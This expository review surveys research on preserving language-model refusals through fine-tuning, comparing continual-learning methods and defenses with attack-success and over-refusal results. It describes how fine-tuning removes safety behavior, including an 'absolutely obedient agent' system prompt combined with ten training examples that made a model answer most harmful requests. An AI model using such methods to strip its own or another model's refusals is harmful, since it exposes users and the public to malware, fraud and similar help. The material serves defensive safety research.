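# Keeping a model's safety training when the party that updates it lacks the developer's data and objectives

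## What continual learning assumes, and who holds what when a model is fine-tuned

Continual learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how a model can learn one task after another. Its central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network's performance on earlier tasks tends to collapse when it trains on a new one. The same problem arises in fine-tuning, when someone trains a finished language model further. The model can lose its safety behavior, among other things, and stop refusing to write malware or help with fraud. Most methods against forgetting assume that whoever runs the new training has the data from the old task, knows what that task required, and can test whether the model still performs it. All three assumptions are usually false for a company that fine-tunes a language model somebody else made safe.

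### Where safety behavior comes from and how fine-tuning weakens it

The developer, the organization that trains a model and makes it safe, works in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The objective is the same for harmful text, such as instructions for a phishing campaign, as for harmless text. Safety behavior comes from the second stage, for which *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) names three common techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with the responses it wants, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and trains the model to reproduce those responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO)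 uses the same kind of comparison, but without the separate model that reinforcement learning from human feedback uses to score answers. The developer's safety data are the prompts and responses that teach a model what to refuse and what to answer. The released model is the one this stage produces, which everyone else receives.

Further fine-tuning by an outsider uses the same machinery with different examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimizes

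Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the released model's weights and each example i has a system prompt s, a user message u and a desired answer a. The sum runs over the new examples and nothing else. If they are all customer-service conversations, then any change that makes those conversations more probable counts as progress, including one that happens to weaken refusals. Training fewer weights offers less protection than many people assume. LoRA, the most popular economical method, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, but the added matrices alter the model's behavior everywhere once the two are combined. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found substantial forgetting even when the trainable part was under 1% of the model's size. They also suspect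 that many practitioners are doing continual learning without realizing it.

Qi and colleagues showed early on that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. They then fine-tuned two models with one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models are long out of date, but *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reports that harmful answers also increased in four newer open-weight models during training on mathematics problems.

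Why this happens is less settled. Alssum and colleagues treat it as ordinary forgetting, with safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second. Qi and colleagues allow for another explanation, a persistent tension between being helpful and being harmless. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that updates for an unrelated task start out almost perpendicular to the directions in weight space on which safety depends, so they look safe, but gradient descent does not keep them perpendicular. The explanation matters in practice because forgetting can in principle be avoided, whereas if the two aims really conflict, every refusal the model keeps would make it less helpful.

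*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) defines the two numbers researchers use to track the damage. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests to which the model gives an answer that a judge, normally another model, labels harmful. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests the model refuses, measured on requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a low ASR alone is weak evidence that safety behavior survived as the developer intended.

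### The ideal objective and what it takes to compute

If one party held everything, it could protect safety behavior by putting it into the training objective:

L_total = L_task + λ·L_safe.

L_task is the model's error on the new examples, L_safe is its error on the safety data, and λ is the weight on L_safe relative to L_task. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use this form for forgetting in general, replacing L_safe with a term for earlier data. In practice, the share of safety examples in the training set often determines λ. Fang and colleagues show that if this share is r, λ = r/(1 − r), so one safety example in every ten gives a λ of about 0.11.

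A larger λ may reduce performance on the new task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the upper bound on lost task performance rises with λ, but an upper bound can rise without the actual loss rising. Marek and colleagues found that models with spare capacity learned new material while their outputs on old material hardly changed. In their experiments, the direct trade-off appeared in small models that had trained on so much text that they had little spare capacity left.

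L_safe is the average of −log p(y | x; θ) over pairs in the safety data, where x is a request and y is the answer the developer considers right. A trainer without the requests can't compute this average, and one who has the requests but not the answers must decide what a safe answer would be, which is a policy question that computation can't settle. The formula also doesn't specify λ, so the trainer needs a test that measures refusals and over-refusals for each value tried.

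Methods from continual learning replace or approximate the second term, and they fall into three families that draw on different remains of the earlier task:

- Replay mixes examples of the earlier task into training on the new one. It takes the safety data itself, and some versions also store the released model's outputs on those examples.
- Penalties on change add a cost for moving away from the released model. A penalty on weights may need the safety data once, to estimate which weights matter for safety. A penalty on outputs needs only a copy of the released model and some prompts to compare on.
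- Merging combines the weights of separately trained models after training has finished. It takes the released model and, in the version that Alssum and colleagues tested, the pretrained model from before safety training as well.

Penalties on outputs are a form of distillation, which trains one model to match another's output probabilities or sampled answers. A common measure of the match is KL divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Some replay methods also use distillation, matching stored outputs on the replayed examples.

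Alssum and colleagues assume that one provider runs both the safety training and the later fine-tuning, and so holds everything that all three families of methods need. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, did not assume access to the old training data, which they noted may be "unrecorded, proprietary, or simply too cumbersome" to use. Their method, developed for image classifiers, runs the new images through the old network, records its outputs for the old categories, and trains the network to keep producing those outputs while it learns the new labels. They regarded joint training on old and new data as the upper limit of what this could achieve, because new images may be a poor sample of the old task. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, report a prevailing view that the method works for two tasks but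 fails over long sequences, and they dispute that it fails over long sequences.

Fine-tuning a safe model once is the two-task case. A file of invoices or algebra problems contains no request that the model should refuse, so holding the model's outputs steady on that file constrains refusals only indirectly. Li and Hoiem also had the advantage of knowing exactly what the old task was and being able to score the network on it afterwards, because a photograph of a dog has a correct label.

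### Who holds what

With language models, the things continual learning requires are split among several parties. The table shows what each party usually has, though individual products differ in some respects.

| Party | Weights | Pretrained checkpoint | Token probabilities | Safety data | Objective | Choice of loss | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Sets it | Free | Internal and public |
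| Open-weight user | Yes | Often | All | Rarely | Infers it from published policy and the model's answers | Free | Public or self-made |
| Hosted fine-tuning customer | No | No | A few per token | No | Infers it the same way | Provider's menu | Public or self-made |
| Deployer who changes only prompts, memory or filters | Unchanged | Not needed | Depends on the model | No | Infers it, and adds its own rules | None, since no training takes place | Public or self-made |

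Users of an open-weight model can compute anything the model computes and train it with any loss they like, but they are poorly equipped to preserve its safety training because publishers almost never release the training data. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to proprietary sources, the value of work by paid annotators, and licensing and privacy problems. Of the four model families that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo2 came with its training corpus.

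A hosted customer sends data to the provider, which trains the model on its own servers. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that such customers never have access to the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* lets the customer choose supervised, DPO or reinforcement training and set the number of passes, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* offers much the same settings. There is no field for a loss function, so a customer cannot add L_safe as a separate term. The customer can still put refusals into the training file, which is a manual form of replay. It can also choose a lower learning rate and larger batches, since Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to Llama-2's safety. With DPO, the customer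 can also raise beta to strengthen a penalty for departing from a reference model, but this applies only to training on preference pairs.

Distillation is harder for this customer. Matching a model's full output distribution requires a probability for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, but the interface described in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) returns at most five alternatives for each output token. The customer can still use sampled answers, which carry less information.

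OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other hosted services give their customers far more control. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* trains open-weight models on the company's hardware, but the customer writes the loss function and the training loop and can download the weights. For keeping safety behavior, that customer belongs in the open-weight row.

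The deployer in the last row does not change the weights, so the model cannot forget its safety training in the strict sense. Instructions can still change how a model behaves, though perhaps less than training can. Qi and colleagues wrote a system prompt that told the model it was an "absolutely obedient agent". The prompt did not jailbreak the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but after fine-tuning on ten examples built around it, the model gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 87.3% of the test instructions. Long instructions also add computation to every request and often give less stable results than fine-tuning.

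### Missing data, missing objective, missing evaluation

Three different things can be absent from the updating party's side, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Missing data means the updating party does not have the examples the developer used. For general knowledge, this problem looks close to solved. Riemer and colleagues replaced the unavailable pretraining text with text from the open web, and Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own, prompting Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a document. Both groups largely prevented forgetting once they added a KL penalty. But they measured forgetting on knowledge and general ability, so their results do not show whether substitutes for safety data work as well.

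A missing objective means that the updating party does not know what the developer wanted the model to do. Suppose a released model explains how to pick a lock. The developer may have decided that the information is harmless, or the safety training may have failed on that prompt, and an outsider who sees only the answer cannot tell which. Usage policies reduce this uncertainty, which is why Qi and colleagues built their test from them, but a list of prohibited uses leaves many borderline requests undecided. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that a released model may already comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Training on the released model's outputs therefore preserves its mistakes. Training on safe answers from another source teaches the model that source's policy instead, so the two methods can produce different models from the same prompts.

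An early result from Qi and colleagues suggests that safety examples alone do not restore a model's original level of safety. They repeated the Alpaca run on GPT-3.5 Turbo with safety examples that other researchers had published. Adding 250, 500 and 1,000 examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still about four times the original 5.5%. They attributed the gap to OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, since they had used only supervised examples. But their examples also came from a different source than OpenAI's, and the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes.

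Missing evaluation means the updating party has no adequate test of whether safety behavior survived. This gap is the easiest to overlook, because the fine-tuned model may do its new job well. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide advises customers to hold back part of their own dataset and compare the models on it. This is a sensible way to measure task performance, but it doesn't test refusals unless the dataset happens to contain harmful requests. Public safety benchmarks help, but a narrow selection can mislead. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning consistently weakened refusals more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other subjects, so a test that left out those four categories would have understated the damage.

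## When one party holds everything: the KAUST and Oxford comparison

Alssum and colleagues, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) and the University of Oxford, came close to testing the ideal case because they did the safety training themselves. They trained Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 examples from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, included to discourage the model from refusing too much. The resulting model stood in for the released model. They then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python programming exercises.

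They knew the objective exactly, since it consisted of those 10,000 examples. They averaged the ASR over three public sets of harmful requests, using Meta's classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. After plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model complied with 66.0% of the requests. They tried six continual learning methods to lower that rate.

### How the six methods work and what each one needs

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the classic penalty on weights, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). It minimizes

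L = L_task + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i in the released model and Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight. The penalty works like a set of springs that hold each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the important ones. Suppose two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1, λ is 1, and training shifts each weight by 0.5. The first shift costs ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 and the second costs 0.0125, so training will change the second weight far more readily. The unequal stiffness is essential. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave every weight the same spring, their network forgot less of the old task but could not learn the new one properly.

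The importances come from the Fisher information. The trainer runs a prompt from the old task through the model, samples an answer from the model's own probabilities, and measures how sharply the log probability of that answer responds to a small change in each weight. Squaring these sensitivities and averaging them over many prompts gives Fᵢ. The calculation needs prompts from the safety stage but not the developer's answers, and it may not need many prompts. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared several ways of computing Fᵢ on image classifiers. Using 500 old examples for the calculation, EWC reached 84.6% accuracy on the harder of two benchmarks, compared with 84.9% using all the old data and 69.5% with no protection. EWC therefore needs safety prompts only once, before task training begins. After that it needs only the released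 weights and one importance per weight.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs less. Li and Hoiem's method, carried over to a language model, adds a penalty on outputs:

L = L_task + λ · KL(p_released(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)).

Here x ranges over the customer's own examples. The penalty compares the two models' full next-token probabilities at every token of the customer's answers. LwF uses nothing from the safety stage except the released model.

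In Li and Hoiem's image classifiers, the old and new categories had separate outputs, so a network could in principle satisfy both terms. A language model has a single vocabulary, so the two terms pull the same token's probability toward different values. The combined loss is lowest at a weighted average, in which the customer's token gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the released model's prediction gets the rest. If λ is 1 and the released model gave the customer's token a probability of 20%, the training target is 60% instead of 100%. This restrains the model on everything in the customer's file, including the parts it is supposed to learn.

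The next three methods use replay, and each keeps a small buffer of safety examples at hand throughout the task training. Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) uses the buffer to check each update. At every step it computes two gradients, g on the customer's examples and g_ref on a batch from the buffer. If their dot product is zero or positive, the update for the task doesn't hurt the safety examples, at least for a small step, and training proceeds with g. If the dot product is negative, A-GEM replaces g with

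g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) · g_ref,

which removes the part of the update that would raise the loss on the safety batch. With g = (1, −1) and g_ref = (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (1, 0), so the first weight still changes and the second stays where it is. A-GEM needs safety prompts together with their answers, because without an answer there is no loss from which to compute g_ref.

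Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores prompts with the released model's logits. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, designed it for a network that learns from a continuous stream, and they collected the logits at many points during training. Alssum and colleagues simplified this by computing all the logits z once, from the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. The loss is

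L = L_task + λ · ‖h_θ(x) − z‖²,

where h_θ(x) stands for the logits of the model in training and the second term is an average over the buffer. Buzzega and colleagues matched logits because some information disappears when a network converts them to probabilities.

A language model produces a new set of logits for every token, so the trainer has to choose an answer to feed the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who later built their own version, used the answers stored with the prompts. The logits also take up a lot of storage. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 100-token answer has 3.2 million logits. DER therefore needs safety prompts, answers to feed the model and the released model itself, but it never trains on the developer's answers as correct labels.

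Refresh Learning makes the model forget a little before each learning step, on the theory that networks memorize old tasks too closely. For each batch it first changes the weights by

θ ← θ + γ · F⁻¹∇L + noise,

where γ sets the size of the change, L is the loss, and F is the same Fisher information as in EWC, estimated on the safety task. The plus sign means that this step makes the loss worse. Because F appears as an inverse, the weights that matter least for safety move the most. With the importances from the EWC example, 10 and 0.1, the same gradient would move the second weight a hundred times as far as the first. The noise follows the same pattern, with greater variance for unimportant weights. An ordinary training step follows, on customer data and buffer examples together. Of the six methods this one asks for the most, since it needs safety prompts with their refusals for the buffer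 and also the importances.

MagMax does its work after training has ended. It computes how far each weight has moved from its value θ₀ in the pretrained model, once for the safety-trained model and once for the model after the task:

Δ_safety = θ_safety − θ₀ and Δ_task = θ_task − θ₀.

For each weight, MagMax keeps the larger of the two changes in absolute value, multiplies it by a scaling factor and adds it to θ₀. If safety training moved a weight by 0.3 and its net change from θ₀ was −0.1 after the task, MagMax restores the 0.3. The method relies on the crude assumption that large changes matter more than small ones. It needs no safety examples, but it does need the pretrained checkpoint as well as the released model.

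### Results on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues gave the replay methods a buffer equal to 5% of the task data, or 250 safety examples for GSM8K and SST2 and 500 for code. Each cell in the table shows the ASR, then the score on the new task, both as percentages.

| Method | GSM8K | SST2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
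| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

The three methods that replayed safety examples nearly eliminated harmful answers on all three tasks. Their safety results are too close to rank, but Refresh Learning lost eight points on SST2, unlike A-GEM.

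The loss in performance on the new task is less clear. Alssum and colleagues say DER and A-GEM lose less than two points on every dataset, but their table shows losses of 2.8 and 2.2 points on GSM8K. Neither account is very reliable, because the tests are small. The GSM8K test had 500 questions, so DER's loss is 14 more wrong answers, which could be chance. The code test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and DER solved three fewer than plain fine-tuning did.

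EWC's penalty seemed too weak on GSM8K, where it left most of the damage in place and hardly affected the task score, and too strong on code, where it cut the task score by more than half. A badly chosen λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, might explain some of this. Van de Ven found on one benchmark that the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the method used to compute the Fisher information, which papers rarely describe. The table is therefore decent evidence that EWC is hard to use, but weaker evidence that it can't protect safety behavior.

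LwF's result matters most for anybody without the safety data. It came within a few points of the replay methods on ASR, although it used no safety examples during fine-tuning. This is better than its results elsewhere suggest. In Buzzega and colleagues' tests on images, LwF did worse on average than a version of EWC, but those tests ran through as many as 20 tasks in a row, and here there were only two.

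LwF also had the lowest GSM8K score in the table, as expected from a penalty that competes with the task over every token. The drop was much larger on Mistral-7B, which scored 49.8% on GSM8K after plain fine-tuning, 48.2% with DER and 36.6% with LwF. DER also had a lower ASR than LwF on that model, 7.1% against 12.5%. On Gemma-2B, the smallest model in the study, LwF lost only about two points on the task, but its ASR of 11.1% was well above DER's 4.0%.

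### Harmful examples in the customer's file

A hosted fine-tuning service can't assume that a customer's data are harmless. Alssum and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after replacing some of the task examples with harmful requests and harmful answers from the public dataset BeaverTails. They compared the continual learning methods with existing defenses, including Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and training on the customer's data, and limits how far the model drifts in each phase. The ASR on GSM8K changed as follows.

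| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Lisa | DER | LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 83.3 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 55.6 |
| 30% | 84.8 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 59.9 |

DER held up well, even with about 1,500 harmful examples in the file and only 250 safety examples in the buffer. A-GEM, which had looked just as good on harmless data, rose to 16.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of gradient-correcting methods, which work poorly when two objectives conflict. In addition, A-GEM only prevents an update from worsening performance on the safety batch it sampled, whereas DER pulls the model back toward its old outputs at every step.

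DER also did better than SafeInstr, a defense that mixes safety examples into the training data. With 10% harmful data, SafeInstr's ASR was 5.8% on GSM8K and 7.2% on code, compared with 2.3% and 1.7% for DER. The claim that DER outperforms existing defenses holds less clearly for Lisa, which had a slightly lower ASR than DER on both tasks but worse task scores.

LwF collapsed when the harmful share reached 20%. Alssum and colleagues point to earlier work in which distillation became hard to optimize when the new data differed greatly from the teacher's training data. The loss function gives a simpler reason to expect this failure. On a harmful example, the customer's file contains a compliant answer and the released model would refuse. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives each response about half the probability. LwF has no other source of information about refusals that could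 make refusal more likely.

There is also a problem with the 10% figures for LwF. Its ASR in those runs was 2.7% on GSM8K, 2.1% on SST2 and 4.3% on code, exactly the same as in the main table for harmless data. The task scores on GSM8K and SST2 match as well. (The 2.8% in the table above comes from a separate table, which gives a slightly different figure for the same harmless run.) Adding harmful examples raised the ASR on every task for plain fine-tuning, DER and A-GEM. Each of LwF's three ASR figures is an average over three sets of requests, so they are very unlikely to match to one decimal place by chance, and a copying error seems the best guess.

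No correction appears to have been published, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado were still citing the 2025 preprint in October 2026. KAUST's *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a notice of the thesis defense in which Lama Alssum presented this work, repeats only the general finding that continual learning methods can prevent the loss of safety behavior. Until someone reruns the experiment, it is safest to ignore the 10% row for LwF. The remaining results show that the method works well on harmless data and collapses at 20%, but there is no reliable evidence of the point between them at which it fails.

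### Refusals of harmless requests, and how few safety examples are enough

Protecting safety training also increased over-refusal. Alssum and colleagues tested the models from the 10% runs on three collections of harmless requests that look dangerous. After plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, the model refused 1.3% of these requests, but it also answered most harmful ones. Models trained on GSM8K with DER refused 14.4%, and those trained with Lisa refused 18.0%. On code, the rates were 16.1% for DER and 23.5% for Lisa. Models trained with LwF refused only 3.0% after GSM8K and 2.1% after code, though the problem with the suspect ASR figures may affect these numbers too.

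Alssum and colleagues adopt the usual explanation, that extra safety data make a model more sensitive to anything that looks harmful. The contents of the buffer may also matter. The paper describes the buffer for Refresh Learning as unsafe prompts with refusals, similar to other replay methods. If DER's buffer was like that, it left out the examples that taught the model when to answer, which made up half of the original safety data. The comparison also lacks a refusal rate for the safety-trained model before it learned mathematics. If that model already refused 14% of these requests, DER preserved its behavior, but if it refused 3%, DER made it more cautious than its developers intended.

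The most encouraging result for outsiders is that a small buffer worked nearly as well as a larger one. In the GSM8K runs with 10% harmful data, DER's ASR was 2.3% with 250 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50. Lisa showed much the same pattern. Fifty examples are 0.5% of what the safety training used, so a developer that wanted to help users keep a model safe might not have to publish much. However, these 50 came from the same collection used to train the model to refuse. Qi and colleagues had far less success when they added 250 safety examples from elsewhere to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training, although they also mixed them into a much larger set of ordinary instructions.

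### Which methods survive without the safety data

Without the 10,000 examples, A-GEM, DER and Refresh Learning can't run as Alssum and colleagues ran them. A user could fill the buffer with public prompts instead, but that would be a different experiment, because in theirs the buffer, the safety training and the objective all came from one dataset.

EWC is an intermediate case, because a developer could publish the importances and keep the prompts private. An outsider could also estimate the importances from public harmful requests. But EWC's results were weak even with the right data, so neither option looks very attractive. Anyone with both the pretrained and the released checkpoint can run MagMax unchanged, but customers of most hosted services don't have both. On GSM8K, MagMax left an ASR of 16.0%, a large improvement on 66.0% but far from replay's result.

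That leaves LwF. An open-weight user can apply it without asking the developer for anything, but most hosted customers can't.

It is much less certain that this would work on a model from a real developer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ran a similar test on three models whose developers had done the safety training. They fine-tuned each model on four harmless datasets in turn, without any safety data. Their baselines included EWC and a method close to LwF in design, a KL penalty for moving away from the released model's outputs. The table shows the ASR averaged over the four stages.

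| Model | Plain fine-tuning | KL penalty | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 33.5 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 43.6 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 17.8 | 14.1 |

The KL penalty barely helped. EWC helped a lot on one model and little on the other two. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, EWC did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for LLaMA-3.1, with an ASR of 31.0% against 27.8%. ASR varied widely from one stage to the next, so small differences in these averages mean little.

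None of these results resembles the fall from 66.0% to 2.7% that Alssum and colleagues report for LwF. The experiments differ in ways that could matter. Bach and colleagues trained on four tasks instead of one and at twice the peak learning rate, and their models had received far more elaborate safety training than 10,000 supervised examples.

The strength of the penalty is another plausible cause. In Bach and colleagues' runs, the average score on the new tasks with the KL penalty was level with plain fine-tuning or slightly above it. In Alssum and colleagues' runs, LwF lowered the GSM8K score by 4 points with LLaMA2-7B and 13 with Mistral-7B. A penalty weak enough not to lower the task score may also be too weak to protect refusals. If so, an updating party that chooses λ using only its own task score will tend to set it too low to protect them.

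## Public safety examples or the released model as teacher: the Queen Mary experiment

An outsider who wants to use replay must fill the buffer without the developer's safety data, and public datasets are the obvious substitute. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, at Queen Mary University of London, tried this on two models that other organizations had trained for safety, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They drew 500 examples from WildJailbreak, the public dataset that Alssum and colleagues had used for their own safety training. Here, the dataset had no connection with the developers' safety training because it came out after both models.

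A model can learn from each example in such a buffer in two ways. It can train on the answer stored in the dataset, which reflects the views of whoever compiled it, or it can match the released model's logits for that example. Replay methods often do both at once, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated them.

### Two signals from the same 500 examples

Their loss has three terms:

L = CE(task) + β · CE(buffer answers) + α · MSE(buffer logits, released model's logits).

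CE is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens of the desired answer. MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of logits. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of training:

- With both at 0, the model learns only the task.
- With β at 1 and α at 0, it also trains on the supplied answers.
- With α at 1 and β at 0, it only matches the released model's logits, as in the simplified DER that Alssum and colleagues used.
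- With both at 1, it does both, a method known as DER++.

The buffer held 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspiciously worded requests paired with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept a harmful request only if the released model refused it, and a harmless one only if the released model answered it. For every prompt in the buffer, the dataset therefore contained a refusal if the released model refused and a helpful answer if it answered.

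The two signals still affect training differently. Suppose the released model gives the next word of a supplied refusal a probability of 80%. Logit matching produces no update if the student's predictions already match the teacher's. Cross-entropy, however, keeps falling until the probability reaches 100%, so training on the supplied answers makes the model more likely to refuse than it was at release, and this effect can spread to prompts outside the buffer.

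The weighting adds to the effect. Each task had 5,000 examples, and every pass also included all 500 buffer examples, so safety examples made up 9% of the data. But the loss averages task examples and buffer examples separately within each minibatch, so a single safety example can count as much as all the task examples beside it. In ordinary mixing, it would count as one example among many. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only 0 and 1 for α and β, and only one buffer size, so a user who simply adds public refusals to a training file should expect a weaker effect than they found.

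### Erosion over six task orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used LoRA to train the models to generate code, summarize German text and answer science questions, one task after another. They ran all six task orders without replay and measured ASR on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Averaged over the six orders, Mistral's ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7% and Llama's from 5.8% to 33.5%.

No task order returned either model to its original ASR, but the final figure depended heavily on the order, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. Science questions raised Llama's ASR to only 10.4% when they came first, yet models that learned them last finished at 47.7% on average. A user who tests a task on a fresh copy of the released model may therefore badly underestimate its effect on a copy that has already had other training. The damage doesn't require a variety of tasks either, since three successive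 batches of code alone, with a third as much data, raised ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

### What each signal preserved

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared all four versions over three of the six orders. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and on 500 requests from OR-Bench-hard, which are harder to tell from harmful ones. The table gives average percentages after the third task.

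| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral**, as released | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Task only | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Supplied answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Logit matching | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| **Llama**, as released | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Task only | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Supplied answers | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
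| Logit matching | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Training on supplied answers nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful compliance, but the model then refused two thirds of the hard harmless requests. Logit matching kept both rates within about five points of their starting values. The same contrast is clearest on XSTest for Llama, because the released model already refused so many OR-Bench-hard requests that its refusal rate there had little room to rise.

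The combined method usually scored between the other two. On Mistral, adding supplied answers cut ASR by 68.6 points without logit matching and by 39.6 points with it. On Llama, the combination looks like the best result in the table if low ASR is the priority. The model complied with harmful requests as rarely as it did with supplied answers alone, and it over-refused less than half as often on XSTest.

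Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave the same pattern on both models, and so did one run on Google's Gemma-2-9B. However, automated judges produced all the labels, and the harmful requests were direct, with no attacker adapting prompts to the defense.

Performance on the new tasks did not reveal these differences in safety. Mistral's final code score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 in every version, so a user who checked only task performance could not have distinguished the model that complied with 1% of harmful requests from the one that complied with 70%.

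The logit-matching result also helps explain why the KL penalty, which had no safety data to work with, did so little in Bach and colleagues' tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado instead matched outputs on public safety prompts, which held Llama-3 at 4.9%, compared with 38.3% after task training alone. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different Llama versions, tasks and penalties, but it suggests that an outsider's choice of prompts matters a great deal, even when the teacher is the released model in both cases.

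### The developer's objective is still missing

Logit matching solved most of the missing-data problem here. Mistral and Meta supplied no safety examples, yet the fine-tuned models still behaved much as they had at release. An open-weight user can use this method with 500 public examples and one extra run of the released model over them, but most hosted customers can't.

Logit matching did not address the missing objective. It copied each model's faults along with its intended behavior. At release, Mistral complied with half of the harmful requests, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those answers it considered acceptable. Llama refused 72.4% of the hard harmless requests, which Meta may have accepted to keep its ASR low or may have failed to prevent.

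The supplied answers introduced a different policy, even though the filter had removed every prompt on which the dataset and the released model disagreed. Much of the new policy came from how far the training generalized, which depended on the recipe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried the combined method on Mistral with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, for two of the task orders. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and ASR rose by 5.5 points. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and ASR rose by 1.2 points. Whoever sets the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts is therefore deciding, knowingly or not, how cautious the model should be.

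Which signal is better depends on the user's goal. Logit matching is better for retention in the strict sense, and the user can check the result by running the same tests on the released model. But retaining Mistral's 52.1% ASR would be a poor goal for somebody deploying it to the public. That user has good reason to want supplied answers, but training on them is new safety training and needs its own tests for over-refusal.

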